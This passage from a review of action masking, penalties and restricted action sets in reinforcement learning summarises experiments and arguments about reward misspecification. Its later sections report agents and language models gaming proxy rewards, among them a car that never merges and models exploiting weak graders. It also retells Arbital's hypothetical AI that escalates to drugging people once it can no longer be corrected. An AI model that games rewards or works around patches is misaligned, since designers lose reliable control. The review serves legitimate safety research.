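| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
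| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, agents earned more when the penalty was smaller. Those with a penalty of 0.01 reached a reward of 40, those with 0.1 averaged 30, and those with 1 earned nothing. None of the penalties worked on the larger maps.

The penalties taught the agents which units they could command. With a penalty above zero, agents in all but one setting almost never chose an invalid unit by the end of training. On the larger maps, however, they gathered almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that a large penalty discourages exploration. Masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps, while penalized agents on the larger maps needed between 2,000 and 17,000.

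The mask covered only two of the eight fields, so masked agents could still give invalid orders, such as sending a worker in an impossible direction. This incomplete mask was still enough for agents to solve the task. The experiment used one simple task and a short training period, and the penalized agents might have learned with more training.

### How a mask changes the gradient

A policy network gives each action a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

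π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

To mask an action, the designer replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, which makes its probability practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect with four actions that all have a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a return of 1. Without a mask, the update moves the four scores in the direction

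[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25].

If a mask forbids the third action, the others have a probability of about 0.33 each, and the direction becomes

[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

The third entry is zero because the original score of a masked action has no influence on the probabilities. With a penalty, the agent can still take the third action. If it does so and receives a return of −1, the direction is

[0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25],

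which makes the forbidden action less likely next time. The penalty trains the network to avoid the action, while the mask gives it no direct reason to change the action's score.

This explains why the masked agents did worse without their mask. On the largest map, they chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than any penalized agent, because they had learned how to gather resources.

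Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct gradient for the masked policy. They also tried a shortcut in which the agent chooses actions with the mask but updates its network as if there were no mask. On the smallest map, this version scored 59.6 because the agent learned to cross the map for more resources. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training period to reach a score of 40, while the proper mask took 18%. Its policy also changed far more between updates, which could cause problems in harder tasks.

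A mask can also fail during training. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes an agent that learned quickly with a hard mask and then collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all its probability on an invalid action, so when the mask blocked that action, no usable choice remained. An agent with a soft version of the mask avoided the collapse. It needed 0.5 million steps to reach the performance that an agent with a penalty of 0.5 for invalid moves reached in 4 million.

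### Actions suppressed before they become useful

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for why agents without a mask learn so badly, which the proof that masking gives a correct gradient doesn't explain. For example, an agent may have to walk down a corridor to reach a staircase, the only place where the action "descend" works. If it tries to descend in the corridor, it wastes a step, so training lowers the action's score there. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has never reached.

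Their theorem covers policies whose scores have the form z_a(s) = φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of the state and w_a is a list of weights for action a. All n actions start out equally likely. Let s* be an unvisited state in which the action is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the action is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some margin.
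- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0. Here c(s) is the probability of the action in state s, multiplied by how much worse it is than the policy's average action there.

With a learning rate of η, each update then lowers the action's score at s* by

κ = η φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)].

If K_T is the sum of these reductions over T updates, the probability of the action at s* is at most

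π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n.

With 43 actions, the probability starts at 2.3% and falls below 0.01% when K_T reaches 5.5. The bound is exponential in K_T, which is weaker than being exponential in the number of updates, because c(s) shrinks as the action becomes rarer in the visited states, and each update then adds less to K_T.

Designers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its policy random and stops the probability from reaching zero. The theorem gives a lower bound of exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the maximum reward and β is the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the bound is e^(−10,000), which is too small to help in practice. A larger β would raise the bound but also make the agent act more randomly everywhere.

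Zabounidis and colleagues looked for this effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. An agent can descend to the next floor only if it has killed eight monsters and is standing on a ladder. In agents trained without a mask, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. Masked agents descended about half the time or more when they could.

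Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing and carry no penalty, so a wasted step is enough to cause suppression. A penalty would increase the margin in the first condition. The experiment compares a mask with no intervention, so it doesn't measure how much worse the suppression would be with a penalty.

The unmasked agents eventually recovered, so in these tasks the mask mainly saved training time. With the strongest of three network designs, the unmasked agents reached a return of 43.9 after a billion steps, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, they finished slightly ahead, with 19.2 compared with 18.9.

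### Running an agent without its mask

A simulator can usually report which actions are valid, but a real machine often can't. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from their Craftax agents, the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The network had learned very similar features for states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't, because the mask had made the distinction unnecessary.

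Their remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns the task with the true mask. Errors that would change the agent's behaviour count for more. At deployment, the prediction replaces the mask. Agents trained this way reached a return of 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 without it, while agents trained without any mask reached 43.9. The remedy therefore prevents the collapse, but when the true mask is unavailable it gives no higher return than training without a mask. It also requires correct validity labels during training.

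Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, teach the constraint to the network more directly. While training an agent to schedule jobs in a factory, they add to the training loss the term

λ · (total probability of invalid actions in the present state).

This term is a penalty on the policy's probabilities, so the agent can learn from it without taking an invalid action. They use it for the factory's permanent rules and use an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, because the agent gains nothing by learning these outside events. If Zabounidis and colleagues are right, the extra term might also suppress actions in states where they are valid, because it acts through the same shared parameters.

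Sometimes the designer doesn't know the mask in advance. Checking whether a building design meets its requirements, for example, may take a long simulation. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) argue that penalties are a poor way to learn such a mask. One attempt can show for certain whether an action is allowed, but a penalty mixes that answer with noisy rewards. An agent that records the answers separately has no reason to repeat a known violation. If a linear formula in d known features determines whether an action is allowed, and each attempt reveals the formula's exact value, such an agent makes at most d mistakes.

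Reboul and colleagues also show that the timing of these mistakes matters. In one of their examples, the agent can test doubtful actions on the first step of an episode, where a mistake forfeits the whole return, or learn the same facts on the last step, where little reward is left to lose. An agent that always assumes the best about untested actions never chooses the tests on the last step.

### Useless actions and tempting ones

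Most masking experiments forbid actions known to be useless. The mask in μRTS blocks orders that the game would discard, and the mask in Craftax blocks attempts to craft tools without materials. The researchers also evaluate the agents with the same reward used in training. These experiments therefore measure learning speed but do not test whether a mask prevents misaligned incentives.

Unlike a useless action, a loophole earns proxy reward, so masking one may only lead the agent to exploit another. Faster learning could then even work against the designer, since the agent might find the remaining loopholes sooner.

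### Masks built from human knowledge

Masks can also exclude actions that would work but that experts advise against. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tried such masks on three business problems.

In the first problem, cars of mixed colours arrive at a paint shop, and the agent tries to keep colour changes low by storing the cars in several lanes and choosing which to retrieve. Agents without a mask received a penalty of 10 for each impossible move. In one test, they needed 500,000 steps before their episodes earned a positive reward, while agents with a mask on impossible moves earned one from the first episode. Additional masks forced the agent to make certain moves whenever they were available. Two of these moves are provably optimal, and the third follows a rule of thumb. With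 the largest storage area, agents with all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as agents with none.

In the second problem, a company has to keep its electricity use below a limit all day. The agent can turn off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day. Agents without a mask failed in every test. An untrained agent that turns off the air conditioning half the time uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half, so it rarely learns what well-timed use would achieve. The mask allowed the agent to turn off the air conditioning only when forecast demand was above a threshold. With the threshold close to the limit, agents succeeded in every test with perfect forecasts and in 34% of tests with the least accurate forecasts. With the threshold at about half the limit or below, they never succeeded. The mask that worked best contained much of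 the solution, and every test used the same daily pattern of demand.

The third problem shows how a mask can do harm. The agent orders stock for a shop, paying 1 for every unit it stores for a period and a separate cost for every sale it loses. A standard rule says how much to order, but it is optimal only when lost sales are extremely expensive. One mask kept orders close to the rule's recommendation, and another required orders to be at least that large. These are the average costs when delivery times were random:

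| Cost of a lost sale | No mask | Close to the rule | At least as much as the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

When lost sales were cheap, the masks raised costs by 9% and 16% because they excluded better orders. When lost sales cost more, the same masks reduced costs slightly. Stappert and colleagues did not test whether a shaped reward based on the same rule would have raised costs less, and they leave the comparison of masks with reward shaping to future work.

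### Human feedback as reward or as steering

Two older studies by Knox and Stone, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), compared two uses of the same advice. People watched an agent and pressed one button to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. From these signals, a program learned a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts a person's approval of each action in each state.

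The 2012 study used Ĥ to help agents learn with a form of Sarsa. It compared four methods, each with a weight β:

- **Reward shaping** adds βĤ to the reward.
- **Q augmentation** adds βĤ to the agent's value estimates, both when it chooses actions and when it updates the estimates.
- **Action biasing** adds βĤ to the estimates only when the agent chooses actions.
- **Control sharing** makes the agent take the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β.

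Knox and Stone tested the methods on Mountain Car and on a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing, which affect only the choice of actions, did best on both tasks. They outperformed an agent that learned from the task's reward alone and one that only followed Ĥ. Reward shaping did worst overall, and on the pole task it made no significant difference even with the best weight tested. Action biasing and control sharing also worked over a wider range of weights.

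Knox and Stone's explanation is that designers usually want shaping to guide exploration, but a shaped reward does this only indirectly and also alters the agent's value estimates. Steering the choice of actions guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from the task's own reward. They reduced β after each episode for every method except Q augmentation, so the steering was a temporary bias, gentler than a mask because the agent could eventually overrule bad advice. The tasks were small, and the shaped reward was not potential-based, so a better-designed bonus might have done better.

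### Rewards that depend on the learner

The μRTS agents on the smallest map solved the task with a penalty of 0.01 and earned nothing with a penalty of 1. Booth and colleagues found that this kind of sensitivity is common when designers adjust rewards by trial and error. In their small grid world, an agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The true reward is 1 for every step when the agent is not hungry. A proxy reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

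Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true one. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward kept the agent fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps with one algorithm and for 107 steps with another. They call this overfitting, because a reward chosen for its results with one learner may fail with another.

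They then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward and choose an algorithm for the task. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone, but 97% of the participants shaped it anyway. 53% submitted an invalid reward, meaning that its best policy did worse than the true reward's best policy in at least one layout of food and water. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm.

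Most participants judged how good each situation was by itself and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks sensible. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, so if the food is nine steps away, it becomes thirsty on the way 61% of the time and then loses 1 on nearly every step back to the water. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps.

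Unlike the masking experiments on useless actions, this study measured incentive distortion directly, and found it in the work of more than half the participants on a very simple task. Nobody has asked these participants to write a mask, so their error rate with masks is unknown.

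## Experiments on how much freedom the agent is left

Removing useful actions or making the agent's controls coarser can change both how well the agent can do the task and how well it can exploit a faulty reward, unlike masking useless actions. An experiment can show both effects only if the researchers record both the proxy reward and the true reward.

### A car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied what they call optimization power, "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to." They did this by changing the size of the agent's network, the length of its training, the quality of its observations and the precision of its actions.

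One of their four environments simulates cars joining a highway from a ramp. The agent sets the acceleration of the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The agent sees the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. One proxy replaces commute time with the mean speed of all the cars.

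Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there, so its passenger would never arrive. Stopping can give a higher mean speed than merging. Suppose 20 highway cars drive at 10 metres per second if the last car stays on the ramp, and all 21 drive at 9 if it merges. The mean speed is 200/21 ≈ 9.5 without the merge and 9 with it.

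Behaviour changed abruptly above a certain network size, with the proxy reward rising quickly and the true reward dropping. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. They labelled 23 policies trained on this proxy with networks of different sizes and judged seven problematic.

One experiment varied the precision of the controls by rounding the agent's acceleration to the nearest multiple of ε, with the network size fixed. With ε = 0.5, a choice of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and with ε = 0.1 it stays at 0.6. As ε shrank, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed about the same, so a designer who saw only the proxy would have had no reason to prefer the coarser controls.

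This result supports the idea that a restriction can limit the damage from a faulty reward, but it comes from one early test in one environment. The paper doesn't report which of its traffic proxies the test used or which behaviour changed. Rounding doesn't obviously prevent a car from parking on the ramp, because staying still requires zero acceleration, and zero is a multiple of every ε. Coarse controls may have made the loophole harder to learn without removing it.

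### How general the pattern is

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in the trained agents, so a correlation doesn't show that a proxy is safe to optimize.

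The other four cases show that more capable agents don't always exploit a faulty reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

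In the insulin case, whether larger networks did worse depends on whose goals count. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment for a patient who can't easily afford it. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which raised the cost. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. By that standard, the larger networks' treatment would probably count as an improvement.

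Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiment, described earlier, reproduced the blocked ramp, and so did one by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Neither group varied the precision of the controls or the size of the network in this task, so their experiments don't test whether giving the agent more freedom makes the problem worse.

Recent experiments with language models give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A stronger model classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. But 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than before this training.

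*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no clear effect of model size, with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploiting a weak grader at comparable rates as training went on. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report that larger models began to reason explicitly about the proxy reward and how to satisfy it. Size is an imprecise measure of freedom, because a larger model can represent more policies but also starts with more knowledge and learns differently. Rounding the actions of a fixed-size network better isolates the effect of the permitted set.

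### Removing, merging and discretizing buttons

Kanervisto and colleagues tested how the list of available actions affects learning when the goal is the game score. They trained agents on a simple target-reaching task, six Atari games, three Doom scenarios, the platform game Obstacle Tower and four small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II. They present most of the results as learning curves.

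| Change | Helped | Made no clear difference or hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Remove actions | Obstacle Tower, two StarCraft II tasks | No benefit in the other two StarCraft II tasks; lower scores in the harder Doom scenarios and in Enduro, an Atari game |
| Mask unavailable actions | Two StarCraft II tasks | No benefit in the other two |
| Merge buttons into combinations | No clear case | Little difference in Doom, Obstacle Tower and most Atari games; slower learning in the simple task |
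| Replace continuous controls with fixed settings | The harder Doom scenarios | Mixed results in the simple task, depending on the software |

The only quantified difference concerns merging separate choices into one. In the Atari game MsPacman, agents that chose the joystick direction and the fire button separately scored almost a quarter higher than agents that chose from a single list of combinations of the two.

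Removing an action helped most when the action interfered with exploration. In Obstacle Tower, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because random steps backward cancel steps forward. In a StarCraft II task about training soldiers, a minimal list of actions raised the final score considerably. It also raised the score of agents that were still acting at random, because more of their choices were useful.

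In Doom, the smallest set of buttons let the agent move forward, turn left and, in the scenario with enemies, attack. An agent can face any direction by turning left, so these buttons are enough to complete the tasks. In the harder scenarios, where the agent gathers medical kits in a maze or fights enemies, agents with more buttons did better. However, when the researchers replaced the turning buttons with continuous mouse control, agents learned only the easiest scenario.

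The Enduro result is harder to explain. Agents with all 18 Atari actions did better than those with the game's minimal set of nine, although the extra actions do nothing new in that game.

Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and with fixed settings for continuous controls. If the agent learns, the designer can then restore actions to improve its performance. This advice is sensible when the score measures what the designer wants. If the score is a faulty proxy, each restored action might open a loophole, and an abrupt change like the one in the traffic task could occur with no sign of it in the earlier stages.

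*HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks built on Doom, compared agents that had the full set of controls with agents that had a simplified set. The learning algorithm was designed to keep unsafe events within a limit. On the easiest level of each task, agents with the full controls stayed within that limit, so they were safe by the benchmark's own measure, but they earned much less reward than agents with the simplified set. The full controls should allow better solutions, but the extra freedom made learning harder and the agents didn't find them.

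### What coarse controls buy and cost

Coarse controls can remove a loophole, the best intended behaviour, or both. Suppose a car approaches the highway and the agent chooses one braking setting between 0 and 1, in multiples of ε. The proxy uses a sensor that covers the whole ramp except for a small blind spot. Four outcomes matter:

- At 0, the car forces its way into traffic. Both rewards are 6.
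- At 0.25, the car merges smoothly. Both rewards are 10.
- At 0.375, the car stops in the blind spot. The proxy reward is 12 and the true reward is 0.
- At 0.5 or above, the car stops in view of the sensor. Both rewards are 0.

At 0.125, the car merges less smoothly and earns 8 under both rewards.

| ε | Best setting under the proxy | Proxy reward | True reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
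| 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

Halving ε keeps all the agent's old settings and adds new ones, so the best available proxy reward can't fall, but the true reward can rise or fall. With ε = 0.5, the loss comes entirely from excluding the smooth merge, and with ε = 0.125, it comes entirely from the higher proxy reward for the blind spot.

The middle value works here only because merging smoothly takes less precision than stopping in the blind spot. If the smooth merge were at 0.125 and the blind spot at 0.25, the agent would stop in the blind spot with either of the finer controls. The designer would then have to accept the loss of 4 that comes with ε = 0.5, or correct the sensor.

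To choose ε well, the designer has to know roughly how much precision the good behaviour and the loophole each require. Pan and colleagues measured both rewards but didn't identify the behaviours behind them. Kanervisto and colleagues showed how actions affect learning, but they trained their agents on the score they wanted them to raise.

### Withdrawing help after training

A designer may want to guide the agent's actions only during training. This can fail with a mask if the agent comes to depend on it, as the Craftax agents did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of guidance in *Action Shaping*, an offset added to each action during training and removed before deployment.

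Their agents mostly control simulated robots. A network converts the state into a list of features z, and its output layer, the base head, computes an action from them. The researchers added a second head that reads the same features and multiplied its output by an adjustable number α, the gate. Leaving out constant terms, the action is

a = f(W_μ z + αW_h z),

where W_μ and W_h are the weights of the two heads and f keeps the action within its limits. The second head starts at zero and the gate close to zero. Training then adjusts the whole network together, with no penalty on the gate and no schedule for closing it.

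After training, Chen and colleagues removed the second head. Across 20 tasks, this lowered normalized return by 0.006 with the learning algorithm TD3 and by 0.001 with another algorithm, SAC. The gate had typically opened early in training and then moved back towards zero while the base head took over the offset's contribution, a process they call absorption.

Absorption is possible because both heads are linear:

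W_μ z + αW_h z = (W_μ + αW_h) z.

If there is only one feature, z, then a base weight of 2, a second weight of 1 and a gate of 0.5 give the action 2.5z. So does a base weight of 2.5 with the gate at zero. The training loss is therefore the same however that action is split between the two heads.

The gate closes because the updates are noisy. A small disturbance to W_h changes the action in proportion to α, so it has no effect when α is zero. Random updates tend to move a network towards settings that are less sensitive to such disturbances. Chen and colleagues prove that this tendency closes the gate in a simplified model of training, and the agents show the same pattern.

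They then changed the heads to find out when absorption fails. The table gives the loss in normalized return after removing the second head. The results are for six tasks except where noted.

| Second head | Base head | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.003 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 0.38 with TD3, 0.35 with SAC |
| Linear | Nonlinear, plus a linear path | About 0 |
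| Linear, with its own features | Linear | 0.22 with TD3, 0.55 with SAC |
| Linear | Frozen before training (20 tasks) | 0.20 with TD3, 0.25 with SAC |

The base head absorbs the offset only if it can reproduce the offset exactly by changing its own weights. Although a nonlinear base head is more flexible than a linear one, it didn't absorb a linear offset until the researchers gave it a linear path. More training didn't help with a nonlinear second head either. After three million steps instead of one million, removing one with 64 hidden units still lowered performance by 0.91.

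A designer can check whether removing the head is likely to be safe by measuring the size of the offset during training. In tasks where the offset had fallen to a tenth of its peak or less, removing the head had practically no effect on performance. In the others, it lowered performance by about 0.03. On the six tasks, removing the head at or shortly after the peak lowered performance by about 0.09 with TD3 and 0.11 with SAC.

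These experiments don't directly test withdrawing a designer's knowledge, because the second head starts empty and learns from the same reward as the rest of the agent. Chen and colleagues didn't try a hand-built controller. Such a controller would often compute something the base head can't reproduce exactly, so under the condition, the agent would be expected to keep depending on it. The offset also doesn't forbid any action, so the result doesn't show what happens when a designer lifts a ban.

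### Bonuses that can go and corrections that stay

A potential-based bonus needs no such check, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy is the same with and without it. An action offset has no equivalent theorem, because a different action leads to different states, and these effects don't cancel along the path as the potentials do. But the theorem covers only the best policy, and Chen and colleagues measured the policies that agents learned.

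When the base controller is frozen, as in the block-insertion task described earlier, the designer has to keep both the controller and the learned correction. The controller's rules never change, so it can't learn to make the correction itself. The correction can't be used alone either, because it has learned to add to the controller's commands, not to replace them.

The frozen agents in *Action Shaping* show an extreme form of this dependence. They scored 0.33 (TD3) and 0.37 (SAC) with the second head, and about 0.01 without it. Their frozen base was an untrained network, whereas a competent controller could still do part of the task alone. Designers who want to withdraw a controller or a correction can reduce its influence on a fixed schedule during training, which gives the agent time to adapt.

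If a designer relies on a limit to keep a correction safe, the limit must stay in place as long as the correction does. Limiting the size of each correction doesn't limit the combined effect of a long series of them. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues describe an insulin treatment policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

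One experiment compared six penalties for departing from a base policy whose true return was −72,600. Two of the penalties measured only differences in action probabilities, and the better of them gave −73,400, no improvement on the base policy. The other four took account of which states the agent reached, and the best of them gave −47,600. The experiment tested only penalties, but small changes to actions can also accumulate under hard limits.

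## Reports of blocked behaviour returning in another form

When the corridor's designer banned pushing the door, an agent with a large enough bonus paced back and forth instead. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that designers should expect this whenever they exclude bad behaviours one at a time. Three cases that seem to support the argument involve quite different failures: a program that designed fleets for a war game, a StarCraft player and a robot arm.

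### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a search ranks a behaviour X highest, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with X. Similar behaviours usually share the features that gave X its high score, so the new top-ranked behaviour may be X′, the one most like X that doesn't trigger P. The same applies to outright bans.

Arbital gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalize giving people any psychoactive drug by force, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. After one more penalty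 it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The programmers begin round i with a utility function U_i, which scores outcomes. The best attainable option under U_i is X_i, which is undesirable. They add a penalty P_i to get U_{i+1}, and the best option becomes something acceptable. When the AI's options then expand, the best option under U_{i+1} becomes X_{i+1}, which resembles X_i but differs just enough to avoid P_i.

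This pattern depends on new behaviours becoming available in each round. If the list of behaviours is finite and never grows, patching must end, because the designer needs at most one ban for each loophole that outscores the intended behaviour. The corridor needed two bans. If new options keep arriving, a system that passes every test today may still fail after the next improvement.

Arbital gives three preconditions:

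- **A goal-directed search.** The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or some other search is at work, so that a block at X can lead to another option that meets the same criterion.
- **A rich domain.** Nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of X. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, so a designer who bans the centre can check that no other square works in almost the same way. A ban on heroin leaves countless other chemicals.
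- **No full specification of value.** The designers can't state exactly what they want. People can't list all the good moves in chess, but a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of a win.

These conditions also suggest that a ban should hold when the banned behaviour earns no reward. The masks in μRTS, for example, blocked orders that accomplished nothing, so the agents had no reward to gain by finding substitutes.

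### Listing what is allowed

Arbital advises designers to list the strategies an AI may use, in conservative categories, instead of permitting every conceivable policy except the banned ones. With a list of bans, the AI can use any harmful strategy that nobody thought to exclude. A list of allowed strategies closes such loopholes by excluding every new option until somebody approves it, but this also excludes good options that the designers overlooked.

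The protection an allowed list gives depends on what its entries describe. If the can robot's list contains "drive", "reach" and "pick up", the robot can still take half-full cans from desks, because every step is on the list. A list of complete controllers that engineers have tested would prevent this, but the robot could then do only what the engineers had already worked out.

### Replies to the argument

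A designer can treat patches as examples of a general rule. Suppose the can robot takes a half-full can from a desk, and the designer forbids taking cans from desks. The robot then takes another from a meeting table, and the designer forbids that too. If the robot follows only these two rules, it may next take one from a windowsill, but if it learns what the rules have in common, it might leave alone any can that somebody is still drinking from.

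This should work best when the intended lesson is also the simplest one that fits the patches, which it may not be. If the designer only forbids thefts that somebody noticed, "take cans when nobody is watching" fits the patches just as well. Arbital also doubts that examples labelled by people would be enough. The boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated, though the single word "poisonous" makes it sound simple, and Arbital expects the boundary around undesirable strategies to be complicated too.

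Another reply is that a patch doesn't have to make a loophole impossible, because the agent will prefer the intended behaviour once every loophole is worth less than it. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 10, and a loophole earns 12 if it works and 0 if it fails. If a patch lowers the agent's chance of success from 95% to 80%, the loophole's expected reward falls from 11.4 to 9.6, so the agent does the task as intended. On this view, repeated patching is ordinary debugging, and each round makes the remaining loopholes harder to use.

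Some limits weaken many loopholes at once. If the can robot's reward stops at 20 cans a day, the robot gains nothing by tipping out its bin a hundred times, though it may still tip out the bin to reach 20 with less driving. A time limit rules out plans that need long preparation. Such limits also rule out useful work that needs a large scale or a long plan.

The reply is convincing for an agent of known ability. But if the agent improves and its chance of success rises to 90%, the loophole is worth 10.8 and becomes the best choice again. Arbital's story is about an agent that keeps improving, so the disagreement is largely about whether the designer's limits leave enough margin.

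In the discussion below Arbital's article, a commenter named Paul accepts the argument but thinks it counts only against systems that maximize an explicit goal with a list of exceptions. Paul considers that design hopeless and expects reasonable developers to try something else. The reply is that advanced systems will probably still search for the maximum of something over a rich domain. In reinforcement learning, at least, designers do write explicit rewards and patch them, so the argument applies to much of what they build.

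### Eurisko and the changing rules

Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. He applied it to a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fights the other fleets. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the program's fleets won the national tournaments in both 1981 and 1982, although the rules changed in between.

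Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Eurisko also exploited odd details of the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

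Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes several designs that led to rule changes. The table combines both of Lenat's accounts.

| Design | Rule change for 1982 |
|---|---|
| Fighters that carried themselves into battle, without a carrier | Players could no longer build them |
| Warships that served as fuel tenders and swapped places with damaged ships at the front | Swapping was no longer so quick |
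| A tiny ship too agile to hit, which could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs | Players could no longer repair damaged ships |

The rules explicitly permitted the swap, but other players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a battle close to stalemate. The publishers had approved the move without foreseeing a fleet built around it, which illustrates the weakness of an allowed list of single moves.

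Eurisko's 1982 fleet was nearly the opposite of its first. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. One new trick was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet. According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, adds that the organizers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. After the second win, the organizers asked Lenat not to compete again, and he complied.

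This is a clear case of relocation. Under the new rules, the old designs disappeared and the search found other exploits. But the winning fleet didn't move to the nearest unblocked strategy, since it went from heavy armour to none. Eurisko reused a more general rule, which it had learned from simulated battles while designing the first fleet, that the best designs were nearly, but not quite, extreme. For the second tournament, it used this rule to find a ship with almost no defence.

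Besides shrinking the set of permitted moves, the publishers changed the results of the moves that remained. For 1982, they slowed the swap, banned repairs and made large weapons cheaper. In a competition, even a pure ban on one design changes the value of the others, because opponents bring different fleets.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of running time, removing bad rules of thumb and rewarding good ones. He credited himself with 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* argues that even this probably overstates the program's share. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare, so exploiting loopholes in the rules served his purpose and defeated only the publishers'. The case is therefore good evidence about what happens when someone patches a complicated set of rules against a determined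 search, but weaker evidence about what a program does by itself.

### AlphaStar's limits on speed

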